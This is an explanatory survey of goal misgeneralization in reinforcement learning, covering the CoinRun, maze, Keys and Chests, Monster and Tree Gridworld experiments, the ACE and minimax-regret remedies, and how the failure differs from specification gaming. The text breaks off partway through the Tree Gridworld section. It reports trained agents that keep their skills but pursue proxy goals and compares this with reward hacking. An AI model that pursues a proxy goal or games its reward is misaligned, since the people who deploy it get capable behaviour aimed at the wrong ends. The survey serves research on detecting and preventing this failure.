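# Documented examples of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning and language models

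## What counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback in training was correct. In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a game agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

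Goal misgeneralization matters to people who work on AI safety because a correct reward does not prevent it. Much of the earlier work on unintended goals looked for faults in the specification, meaning the reward or other measure designers use to express what they want. Here the specification is correct, but the system learns the wrong rule from a limited set of training situations and applies it to others. Such a system can do more damage than one that stops working, because it remains capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

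### Terms from reinforcement learning

Many of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number: 10 for touching the coin, for instance, and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written $\tau$, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

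$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and the training algorithm changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The trained network doesn't have to contain a copy of the reward function. If training went well, we know only that the network's actions earned a lot of reward in the situations it met during training.

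The policy an agent learns also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the agent's experiences vary from run to run. A number called the random seed fixes these chance elements. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different policies that both earn high reward.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those after it. Experimenters may cause it by moving the coin, the world may change, or the agent's own actions may lead to states it hasn't met before. The idea also applies to a system that never stops learning, where everything up to now counts as training and the next situation is the test.

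Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a problem that can arise in any learning system, with or without rewards. The system picks one function $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, from a large family according to how well it scores on the training data. Two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well in training but give different outputs on the test data. The training score then gives no reason to prefer either one, so the result depends on the system's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some kinds of rule, and on accidents such as the random starting weights. This condition, in which several rules or goals fit the training data equally well, is called underspecification.

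### Booking flights with the wrong weights

Shah and colleagues give a toy example that has no neural network and is small enough to check by hand. Alice wants a program to book her flights. The program describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether any of it is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. It learns by searching for weights that reproduce Alice's past bookings.

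Alice's real preferences have the weights [-1, -5, -3] for cost, stops and night. She prefers to pay less and fly by day, and she strongly dislikes stops. Her two past bookings give four constraints, listed in the table below, where *c*, *s* and *n* are the weights on cost, stops and night. The first constraint, for example, comes from her choosing a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at a cost of 4.

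| Constraint from Alice's bookings | Intended weights [-1, -5, -3] | Learned weights [1, -5, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 7*c* + *n* ≥ 4*c* + *s* + *n* | -10 ≥ -12 | 9 ≥ 1 |
| 7*c* + *n* ≥ 8*c* + *s* | -10 ≥ -13 | 9 ≥ 3 |
| 8*c* + *n* ≥ 5*c* + *s* + *n* | -11 ≥ -13 | 10 ≥ 2 |
| 8*c* + *n* ≥ 7*c* + *s* | -11 ≥ -12 | 10 ≥ 2 |

The learned weights [1, -5, 2] and Alice's own weights both satisfy all four constraints, so both get a perfect score in training. But the learned weights describe a customer who likes expensive flights and flying at night.

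Every flight Alice took was non-stop and every flight she turned down had a stop, so a dislike of stops is enough to explain all her choices. The weights [0, -5, 0], which ignore price and time of day, satisfy all four constraints. We therefore can't tell from her bookings whether she likes or dislikes high prices or flying at night.

The two sets of weights lead to different bookings when the available flights all have the same number of stops. Take an invented list of three non-stop flights: one by day at a cost of 3, one by day at a cost of 6, and one by night at a cost of 9. Alice's weights give them scores of -3, -6 and -12, so she would book the first. The learned weights give 3, 6 and 11, so the assistant books the third, which Alice likes least. In the test that Shah and colleagues construct, the assistant also chooses the flight Alice likes least. A single past choice of a cheap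 non-stop flight over a more expensive one at the same time of day would have ruled out the learned weights.

No one gave the assistant bad feedback, and it did not malfunction either. It compares features and finds the maximum as reliably as before.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define the failure for reinforcement learning. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an arbitrary rule. To make "looks more like" precise, they borrow a distinction between agents, which are policies directed at a goal, and devices, which are policies that nobody optimized for anything. Each kind gets a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates:

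$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

In the agent mixture, $R$ runs over possible reward functions. The term $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent in pursuit of $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$. A common choice makes this probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that trajectories become more likely the more of that reward they collect. In the device mixture, $d$ runs over policies of any kind, $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ is again a prior, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is simply the probability that $d$ produces $\tau$ when it runs in the environment. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if test reward is low and

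$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

holds on average over the trajectories that the policy produces in the test environment.

An agent whose goal is one corner of a maze would take a direct path there, while very few arbitrary policies would follow that path. No goal makes aimless wandering more likely in the same way. The same method also gives a probability for each candidate goal $R$ given the behaviour $\tau$, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

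Langosco and colleagues computed the two mixtures for a small gridworld, but they acknowledge that the definition has limited practical use because a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and the sums become intractable in large environments. In their video-game experiments, they rely on the agents' visible behaviour instead.

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with the effort of teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the instructions to a language model, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the model, without tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the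 intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they set no threshold for "quickly".

The flight assistant easily meets this definition. It learned only three meaningful numbers, so quick tuning can just mean typing in new ones. With the numbers set to [-1, -5, -3], the program books exactly what Alice wants, so it has the capability even though it books expensive night flights with the numbers it learned.

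The two definitions differ most clearly over systems that could not have done the intended task. Suppose Alice cared most about the airline, which the assistant does not record. The assistant might still consistently book expensive night flights. The definition of Langosco and colleagues, if extended to this case, would count it as goal misgeneralization because the behaviour is goal-directed but earns low reward. Shah and colleagues would class it as a capability failure, because no quick change to the three weights would produce the right bookings. Their extra condition seems worth having, because without it the label would also cover systems that cannot tell right choices from wrong ones, and those need better capabilities rather than better goals.

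The two definitions also differ in scope. Langosco and colleagues limit theirs to reinforcement learning, where skill roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward function. They find skill and goal hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues apply the term to any learning system, including image classifiers that rely on an incidental feature of their training images.

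Neither definition requires the system to have an internal goal. Langosco and colleagues base theirs on trajectories, and Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent a goal or have a desire to pursue it. A shallow heuristic that links a cue to an action without representing any goal can therefore satisfy both.

Langosco and colleagues first called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure", a term Evan Hubinger had used in 2020. They switched to the current name, which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to avoid having two names for one phenomenon and partly because readers could confuse the old term with errors in the reward.

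### How low is low reward?

Both definitions use the word "low" without defining it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but never say what counts as low reward, and that Shah and colleagues set no reference value, although they plot a random policy for comparison in two of their examples.

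How bad a case of goal misgeneralization looks depends on the baseline. Almost any misdirected agent does badly compared with the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues instead propose measuring harm against the value that would result if nobody deployed an agent at all. An agent that misses the coin and runs to the end of the level earns 0, the same as if there were no agent, so by this standard it is useless but not harmful. A misdirected agent can do worse than no agent only if the environment also contains something to lose. The numbers in a study therefore mean little unless the reader knows which baseline it uses.

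### When the skills themselves fail

In capability misgeneralization, an agent's skills fail in the new situation. Shah and colleagues flipped one game agent's view of its world upside down, and the agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. Low reward alone cannot distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, because an agent stuck against a wall and an agent that runs past the coin may both earn 0.

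The difference matters for safety because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad states. An agent that fails by doing nothing also tends to cause little harm.

Experimenters can check whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or merely lacks skill by scoring it on the goal they suspect it of pursuing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this for a proxy goal, meaning one that earned similar reward in training because it was correlated with the intended goal. They wrote a reward function for the proxy, which they never used in training, and measured how much of this reward each trained policy collected over 512 steps on a batch of 256 levels where the two goals require different behavior. The trends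 in this proxy return mirrored those in the true return, which suggests that the policies had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. They also measured performance on levels where the two goals agree, since a policy that fails there too probably lacks skill. The method requires experimenters to guess the proxy first.

### Telling it apart from specification gaming

Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a flawed reward but is not what the designers wanted. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, attribute it to a poor choice of what to reward. The longer paper by Shah and colleagues distinguishes what the designers want, the specification they train with, and how the system behaves. Specification gaming comes from a gap between what the designers want and the specification, which the literature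 also calls outer misalignment, while goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the specification and the system's behaviour, or inner misalignment.

When the reward function is clear, applying it to the new behaviour easily distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward gaming. A system that games its reward scores highly, whereas one with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, as Langosco and colleagues note.

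Often there is no explicit reward function, only a record of what people approved of in the situations that came up. The failure can then be classified by asking which behaviour the training feedback would have rewarded in the situation where the system failed. If it would have rewarded the intended behaviour, the feedback was sound but didn't cover the case, and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If it would have rewarded what the system did, the feedback was at fault, and the failure is specification gaming.

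Alice's assistant counts as a case of goal misgeneralization. If the test list had come up during training, Alice would have booked the cheap day flight, and her choice would have counted against the learned weights. If the training bookings had instead come from a travel agent who earns commission on expensive tickets, the assistant might have learned the same weights and made the same booking for Alice. That would not be goal misgeneralization, because the feedback would have favored that booking. The designers' mistake would have been to train the assistant on the travel agent's choices.

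The test can be hard to apply because it depends on judgements that nobody made. Raters might have disagreed about the situation or followed conflicting instructions, and then the test has no clear answer. This problem gets worse as systems become more complicated and the feedback grows larger and messier. Some real cases will therefore probably stay unclassified, and it seems better to admit that than to force them into one category.

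### What makes a good example

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has only memorized a fixed sequence of moves has no general skills to apply to the wrong goal. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet, because complex environments contain many proxies, but they are not sufficient. Whether a system learns the proxy also depends on its inductive biases, and they expect it to do so when the proxy relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often than the intended goal. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for producing offspring but led to people who care more about food and love.

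For their own collection of examples, Shah and colleagues set three criteria:

1. Misgeneralization: the model behaves well in the training setting and then badly in the new one, without any further training there.
2. Robust capabilities: the model has clear capabilities that it visibly retains in the new setting.
3. Attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible in the new setting.

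The third criterion decides most cases. Shah and colleagues list an image classifier that experimenters deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It then answered "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise, so one can fairly say that it detects snow well. Another classifier on their list, for skin lesions, was more likely to report a malignant lesion if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues read this as a goal of detecting rulers, but the case looks weaker because a raised likelihood is far less than near-perfect ruler detection.

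The criteria are also looser than the definition. The second criterion requires only that the model visibly keep some capabilities, which an observer can verify by watching the system. The definition requires the specific capabilities needed for the intended goal, and strictly speaking, verifying those takes a tuning experiment. An example can therefore satisfy all three criteria without being shown to meet the full definition.

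Even in a good example, the agent's behavior fits more than one goal. The flight assistant's choices at test fit both the weights [1, -5, 2] and the weights [0.999, -5, 2]. That difference is harmless, but some differences matter. For example, an agent that always runs to the right-hand end of a level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues require only that one plausible proxy goal fit the agent's behavior. To choose between rival proxies, they had to build more environments in which those proxies would also lead to different behavior.

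## Game agents that learned where the reward was

Several of the clearest cases of goal misgeneralization come from one experimental design. Experimenters train an agent in a game where the rewarded object is always in the same place, then move the object in new levels and see whether the agent goes to the object or to its old place. The agent gets no training on the new levels, so it can't learn to correct itself.

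### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade-style games for studying how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A program generates each level with different terrain and hazards, and the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. Good play on new levels is therefore decent evidence of skill rather than memorized moves.

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. Procgen normally puts the cheese in a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues kept it in the top right corner during training, an idea they took from Evan Hubinger.

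Both agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. PPO trains an actor, which alone chooses the agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned slightly different proxies. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

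When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random spots within reach, the agent still cleared the obstacles but ran past the coin. The mouse similarly found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner, wherever the cheese was. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved alike. In CoinRun, the proxy seems to be "move right" rather than "reach the wall", since the agent kept going when the experimenters let it walk through the wall.

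Other groups have observed the same failure. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind posted videos of their own CoinRun agent, which dodges the monsters, reaches the right-hand end and earns nothing before time runs out. They label these clips cherry-picked and also provide a random selection. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show an agent that jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found the same failure when they trained their own PPO agent and tested it on 1,000 levels.

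### How much variety prevents the failure

A fair objection to this design is that nothing in training favours the coin over the right-hand end, so the agent's choice reflects only its inductive biases. A more demanding experiment adds some training levels where the object is not in its usual place, and measures how many the agent needs to learn to pursue the object. The table lists four experiments of this kind.

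| Game and study | Variation in training | Behaviour with the object anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin in a random place in 2% of levels or more | Much better at 2%, and better still with more |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin spread over the rightmost 20% of the level | Agent collects the coin anywhere |
| Corner maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese within a corner region of size 1 to 16 | Slow improvement; location remains a proxy until the region is quite large |
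| Corner maze, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Cheese in a random place in 0.001% to 10% of levels | Agent goes for the corner until the share is around 10% |

The 2% result is the most encouraging. It is also a bit surprising, because the levels with a randomly placed coin give the agent so little reason to change. An agent that always runs to the end loses nothing on the other 98% of levels, and on the 2% it still bumps into the coin perhaps half the time. An agent that ignores the coin therefore misses only about 1% of the available reward. Over 200 million steps, that loss was apparently enough to change the agent's behavior.

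A proof in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows when such a small cost may not be enough. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the two goals and that the return on any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return falls short of the best possible by at most

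$$\alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 = \alpha$$

In practice, training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that it does happen. They use a new version of the corner maze, with the cheese in the top left and a simpler way of placing walls. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed about 10% varied levels, compared with the 2% that had worked in CoinRun. These results don't contradict each other, since the games differ, but 2% clearly isn't enough in every game. Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 2%, so their results don't show where the threshold for CoinRun lies.

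The failure can also be partial. In one test, the experimenters kept the walls and the starting point the same and put the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents with more varied training succeeded in a larger share of those positions.

The two experiments that placed the coin in a wider area near the end of the level are harder to reconcile. Shah and colleagues used a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They trained 10 agents from different seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. They placed the coin at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so "the rightmost 20%" presumably means three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%. If so, the coin was short of the end in two thirds of the training levels. The agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though the coin was never far from the end during training.

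The maze agent had similar help, because when the region where the cheese could appear was more than a cell or two wide, the cheese was usually outside the exact corner. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the agent kept heading for the corner even though it had become an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

The shape of the levels may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent starts at the far left, so it passes every place where the coin could be as it runs to the end. The rule "run right, and grab the coin if it comes close" would therefore succeed wherever the coin was. In a maze, the route to the corner may not pass the cheese, in which case a similar rule fails. This guess would be easy to test by starting the CoinRun agent to the right of the coin and seeing whether it turns back. If it doesn't, then the wider range of positions taught it to notice coins but didn't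 remove its habit of running right.

Adding varied levels by hand also requires designers to know what to vary. The minimax regret method tries to avoid this by training the agent on levels where it does badly compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is reachable but away from the corner, and low regret when the cheese is in the corner. A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and feeds them back into training. It will therefore keep choosing levels with the cheese out of place, even if these were rare to begin with, until the mouse learns to go for the cheese.

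In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods in the study led to correct generalization when 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese in a random place, and some did so with an even smaller share. Ordinary training failed at 1%. An adversary that only replays earlier levels can't amplify a type of level that never appears, so if no levels have randomly placed cheese, it must be able to move the cheese itself. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels it finds, which is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze but much harder for most things people want from a machine.

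### What an agent blind to the coin would score

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin still collects it often, because the coin tends to lie on ground the agent has to cross anyway. A success rate of 50% or 60% with a randomly placed coin therefore doesn't show that the agent pursues the coin half the time. To find out whether it pursues the coin at all, experimenters need to compare its score with that of a similar agent that can't see the coin. Three groups have made this comparison using different methods, and their results differ slightly.

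Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would hit the coin if it ignored it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the coin and ran on to the end less often than this baseline predicts. Taken at face value, this means that the coin has some influence on the agent's behavior. But the comparison may be flawed, because a run counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and also reaches the end. If the baseline counts every miss as a failure, including runs in which the player dies on the way, then the baseline failure rate is too high, and some or all of the gap has nothing to do with the coin.

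Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and tested the original agent again. It earned nearly the same reward. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the same agent plays both times and only the coin's visibility changes. The figures are averages over 10 seeds, so some agents' attraction to the coin could cancel out others' aversion to it, but that seems unlikely.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote a script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It got the coin 55.50% of the time. Their standard agent, trained as much as the one in the original experiment, got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, a lead of 3.63 percentage points. If the script also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so luck with the levels can't explain the lead. But the script doesn't react to monsters or lava, and Armstrong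 and colleagues think it plausible that the whole lead comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding them and at not getting stuck.

These percentages differ from the ones that Langosco and colleagues plot. Armstrong and colleagues note the discrepancy and say one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the two teams had used different baselines. Comparing each agent with its own baseline therefore makes more sense than comparing scores across the papers.

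On that reading, any pull is weak. The lead of 3.63 points probably overstates it, since some of the lead surely comes from better dodging. The lead could still understate the pull, because the trained agent also has habits that lose it coins. In one level, it stays at the left because of the monsters ahead, although it could reach the coin and end the episode before they arrive.

Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. The first agent asked whenever its choice of action looked uncertain. It rarely asked near the coin, where one would expect it to hesitate if it had noticed that the coin was in an odd place. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. The help improved its score, but asking at random moments worked better, probably because it brought in the expert earlier.

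They then trained another policy, this time on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. Given the raw screen as input, this policy called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Given only features from the second-to-last layer of the first agent's network, it called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It tended to call for help near ledges, where the coin often lay in these levels.

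Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, which may go too far. Ledges could have been such a good cue that the helper policy never learned to use a faint trace of the coin, and a different training run might preserve more of that trace. Still, the result fits well with the invisible-coin test at DeepMind, because a coin the network hardly registers can't do much to attract the agent.

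The coin's pull on the agent is therefore most likely between zero and a few percentage points, at least for agents trained with the coin only at the end of the level. The original description of an agent that ignores the coin is almost literally true, and CoinRun is a clearer example of goal misgeneralization than a 59% success rate suggests.

### A claimed fix

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their script in order to test a remedy, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Training on levels with a random coin works, but someone has to supply the correct reward in those levels. ACE tries to do without it, in five steps:

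1. The agent trains on ordinary levels with the coin at the end, which yields examples of situations that did and didn't bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with a random coin, mostly by moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps. It receives no reward information there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and proposes two reward functions. One of them turned out to match reaching the right-hand end, and the other matched getting the coin.
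4. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each function and picks the right one. This choice supplies a single bit of information.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with a random coin, using the chosen function as its reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, 16.20 percentage points more than the script. A "prudent" version, which skips the human choice and pursues the average of the two functions, got it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues show a level where the standard agent and the ACE agent both jump over the coin, but only the ACE agent goes back for it. Its return is good evidence that its goal changed, because better dodging wouldn't make an agent turn round.

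The paper presents this as solving the CoinRun challenge, which seems generous because the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Without a score for an agent trained on random-coin levels with the true reward, we can't tell how many of those misses were avoidable. ACE also had 100,000 steps of practice on the new kind of level, while the standard agent had none. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice with a reward for reaching the end.

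Another, more basic limit is that the human's single bit helps only if the intended goal is one of the two candidates. In CoinRun, the experimenters had changed only the coin's position, and everyone knew what the two candidate goals were. A change in the real world would usually leave many more possible goals.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the paper's five authors, have a financial stake in the result because they cofounded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that the company had recently raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million and that a patent on ACE was pending. Gorman, its chief executive, suggested robotics and content moderation as possible uses. The article also said that the previous best agent did only about 4% better than one that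 acts at random. In the paper, that comparison is with the script, which always moves right and so plays much better than a random agent would.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the ACE result. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes the crucial third step only in outline, so an outside group would find it hard to try. However, three other teams, including Armstrong's, have reproduced the original failure by training agents that run past the coin.

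## Agents that overvalue keys, shields and felled trees

In CoinRun, reaching the right-hand end of the level never earned reward in itself. Researchers have also designed cases where the agent overvalues something that did help it earn reward in training, such as a key that opens a treasure chest. The agent is right to collect some keys but collects too many, which makes it harder to say what goal it has learned.

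### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen maze game, to carry out an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and the key then appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while it holds a key, the chest opens and one key disappears from the inventory. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

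The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Chests were so common that the agent often passed one on its way to the next key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

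The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because chest openings are rare. The agent needs a key to open each chest, so it picks up keys earlier, and at least as often, as it opens chests. Keys bring no reward, but the critic can learn that an agent with a key will probably earn some soon. Training then favours the moves that led to the key. This explanation seems plausible, though the experiment doesn't distinguish it from others.

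*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a new version of the game, in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level. As in the corner maze, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels had more keys than chests.

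Training on high-regret levels also had a weakness in this game. One version of the method estimates the best possible return on a level as the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. When chests are few, the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so the estimate is too low and the adversary skips the levels that would correct the agent. With this estimate, the more flexible of the two adversaries did worse than ordinary training. When given the exact best return instead, the same adversary prevented the failure even when key-rich levels made up only 0.001% of the underlying mix.

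### What a surplus key costs

The following example uses invented numbers. Each level is a straight corridor, and the agent starts at position 0 and moves one position per step. Each opened chest gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The intended policy opens chests as early as possible. The key-seeking policy always walks to the nearest key, opens any chest it passes while holding a key, and looks for chests only when no keys are left.

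- **Scarce keys:** keys at positions 2 and 6, chests at 4, 8, 10 and 12.
- **Plentiful keys:** keys at positions -4, -2, 1 and 2, chests at 4 and 6.

| Invented level | Policy | Steps at which chests open | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce keys | Intended | 4 and 8 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ = 1.21 |
| Scarce keys | Key-seeking | 4 and 8 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ = 1.21 |
| Plentiful keys | Intended | 4 and 6 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.32 |
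| Plentiful keys | Key-seeking | 16 and 18 | 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁷ = 0.37 |

The two policies make the same moves when keys are scarce, so training on that level cannot favour one over the other. With plentiful keys, the key-seeking policy takes the two keys on the right and goes back for the two on the left before walking to the chests, so it opens the same two chests 12 steps later than the other policy.

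The size of the loss depends heavily on the discount factor. With the value Langosco and colleagues used, 0.999, the key-seeking policy would earn 1.97 instead of 1.99, a loss of about 1.2%. Yet they report a much lower average return on the test levels than on the training levels. If they simply swapped the numbers of keys and chests, the best possible score stayed the same, and delay alone can't explain such a drop. The agent probably left many chests unopened, because it ran out of time or was stuck at the inventory display. In the invented corridor, a limit of 15 steps would cut the key-seeking policy's return to 0.

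### Monster Gridworld

In Keys and Chests, the experimenters changed the levels. In Monster Gridworld, the agent's own success changes the situation.

Shah and colleagues put an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. An apple gives a reward of 1, and a collision with a monster gives -1. If the agent has a shield, the collision carries no penalty and destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield gives no reward, and the agent can hold at most 10. It can't reliably outrun the monsters, because they have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn.

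The best policy focuses on shields while monsters are present and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

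During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so a policy that always prefers shields and one that prefers them only while monsters remain both do well. Later in the episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, and the two policies begin to behave differently. The grid and the rewards have not changed. The unfamiliar situation arises partly from the agent's skill, since a less skilled agent would still face monsters at step 100 and would still be right to collect shields.

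The 25-step agents ate more apples than an agent that always prefers shields would, but fewer than the 200-step agents did. Shah and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum of goals, from the intended one to the fully misgeneralized one. They also point out that the training data was enough to identify the intended goal, since the agents ate some apples and were rewarded for them, but were never rewarded for shields.

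Shah and colleagues ran ten seeds per episode length, dropped the best and worst, and averaged the results of the remaining eight agents. An intermediate average could come from some agents switching to apples completely and others never switching. However, their videos, labelled as cherry-picked, show a 25-step agent that switches only partly, so at least some individual behaviour was mixed.

This example is weaker than CoinRun because its result is mixed. The 25-step agent collected neither shields nor apples as well as possible, so it poorly meets the criterion that a goal can be attributed to it. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as "collect apples and shields", which is loose enough to fit many policies.

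### Tree Gridworld

The remedy in Monster Gridworld was to lengthen training episodes. That isn't possible in Tree Gridworld, where Shah and colleagues had an agent learn continuously, with no resets and no separate test phase.

The 10-by-10 grid starts with 10 trees, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it fells. When fewer than 10 trees are left, a new one appears at a random empty spot with probability

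$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of trees left, $n_{\max} = 10$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$. The probability is about 29% with nine trees, 17% with three and 9% with one. With none it drops to one in a million, so felling the last tree does far more damage than felling any other. To earn the most in the long run, the agent should fell fewer trees when they are scarce.

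One policy acted in 256 copies of this grid at once. Shah and colleagues tracked it with a measure they call affinity:

$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}} - \rho_{\text{random}}}{\rho_{\text{greedy}} - \rho_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the return over a 200-step trial with a given number of trees, in which felled trees regrow at once. An affinity of 0 means that the policy fells trees no faster than random movement would, and 1 means that it fells them as fast as a policy that always goes for trees. The published curve marks four points:

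- **A:** The policy is still random and rarely fells a tree, so there are usually 10 trees.
- **B:** The policy has become good at felling, and reward has just peaked. It still goes for trees when only one to three are left, and most copies of the grid lose all their trees.
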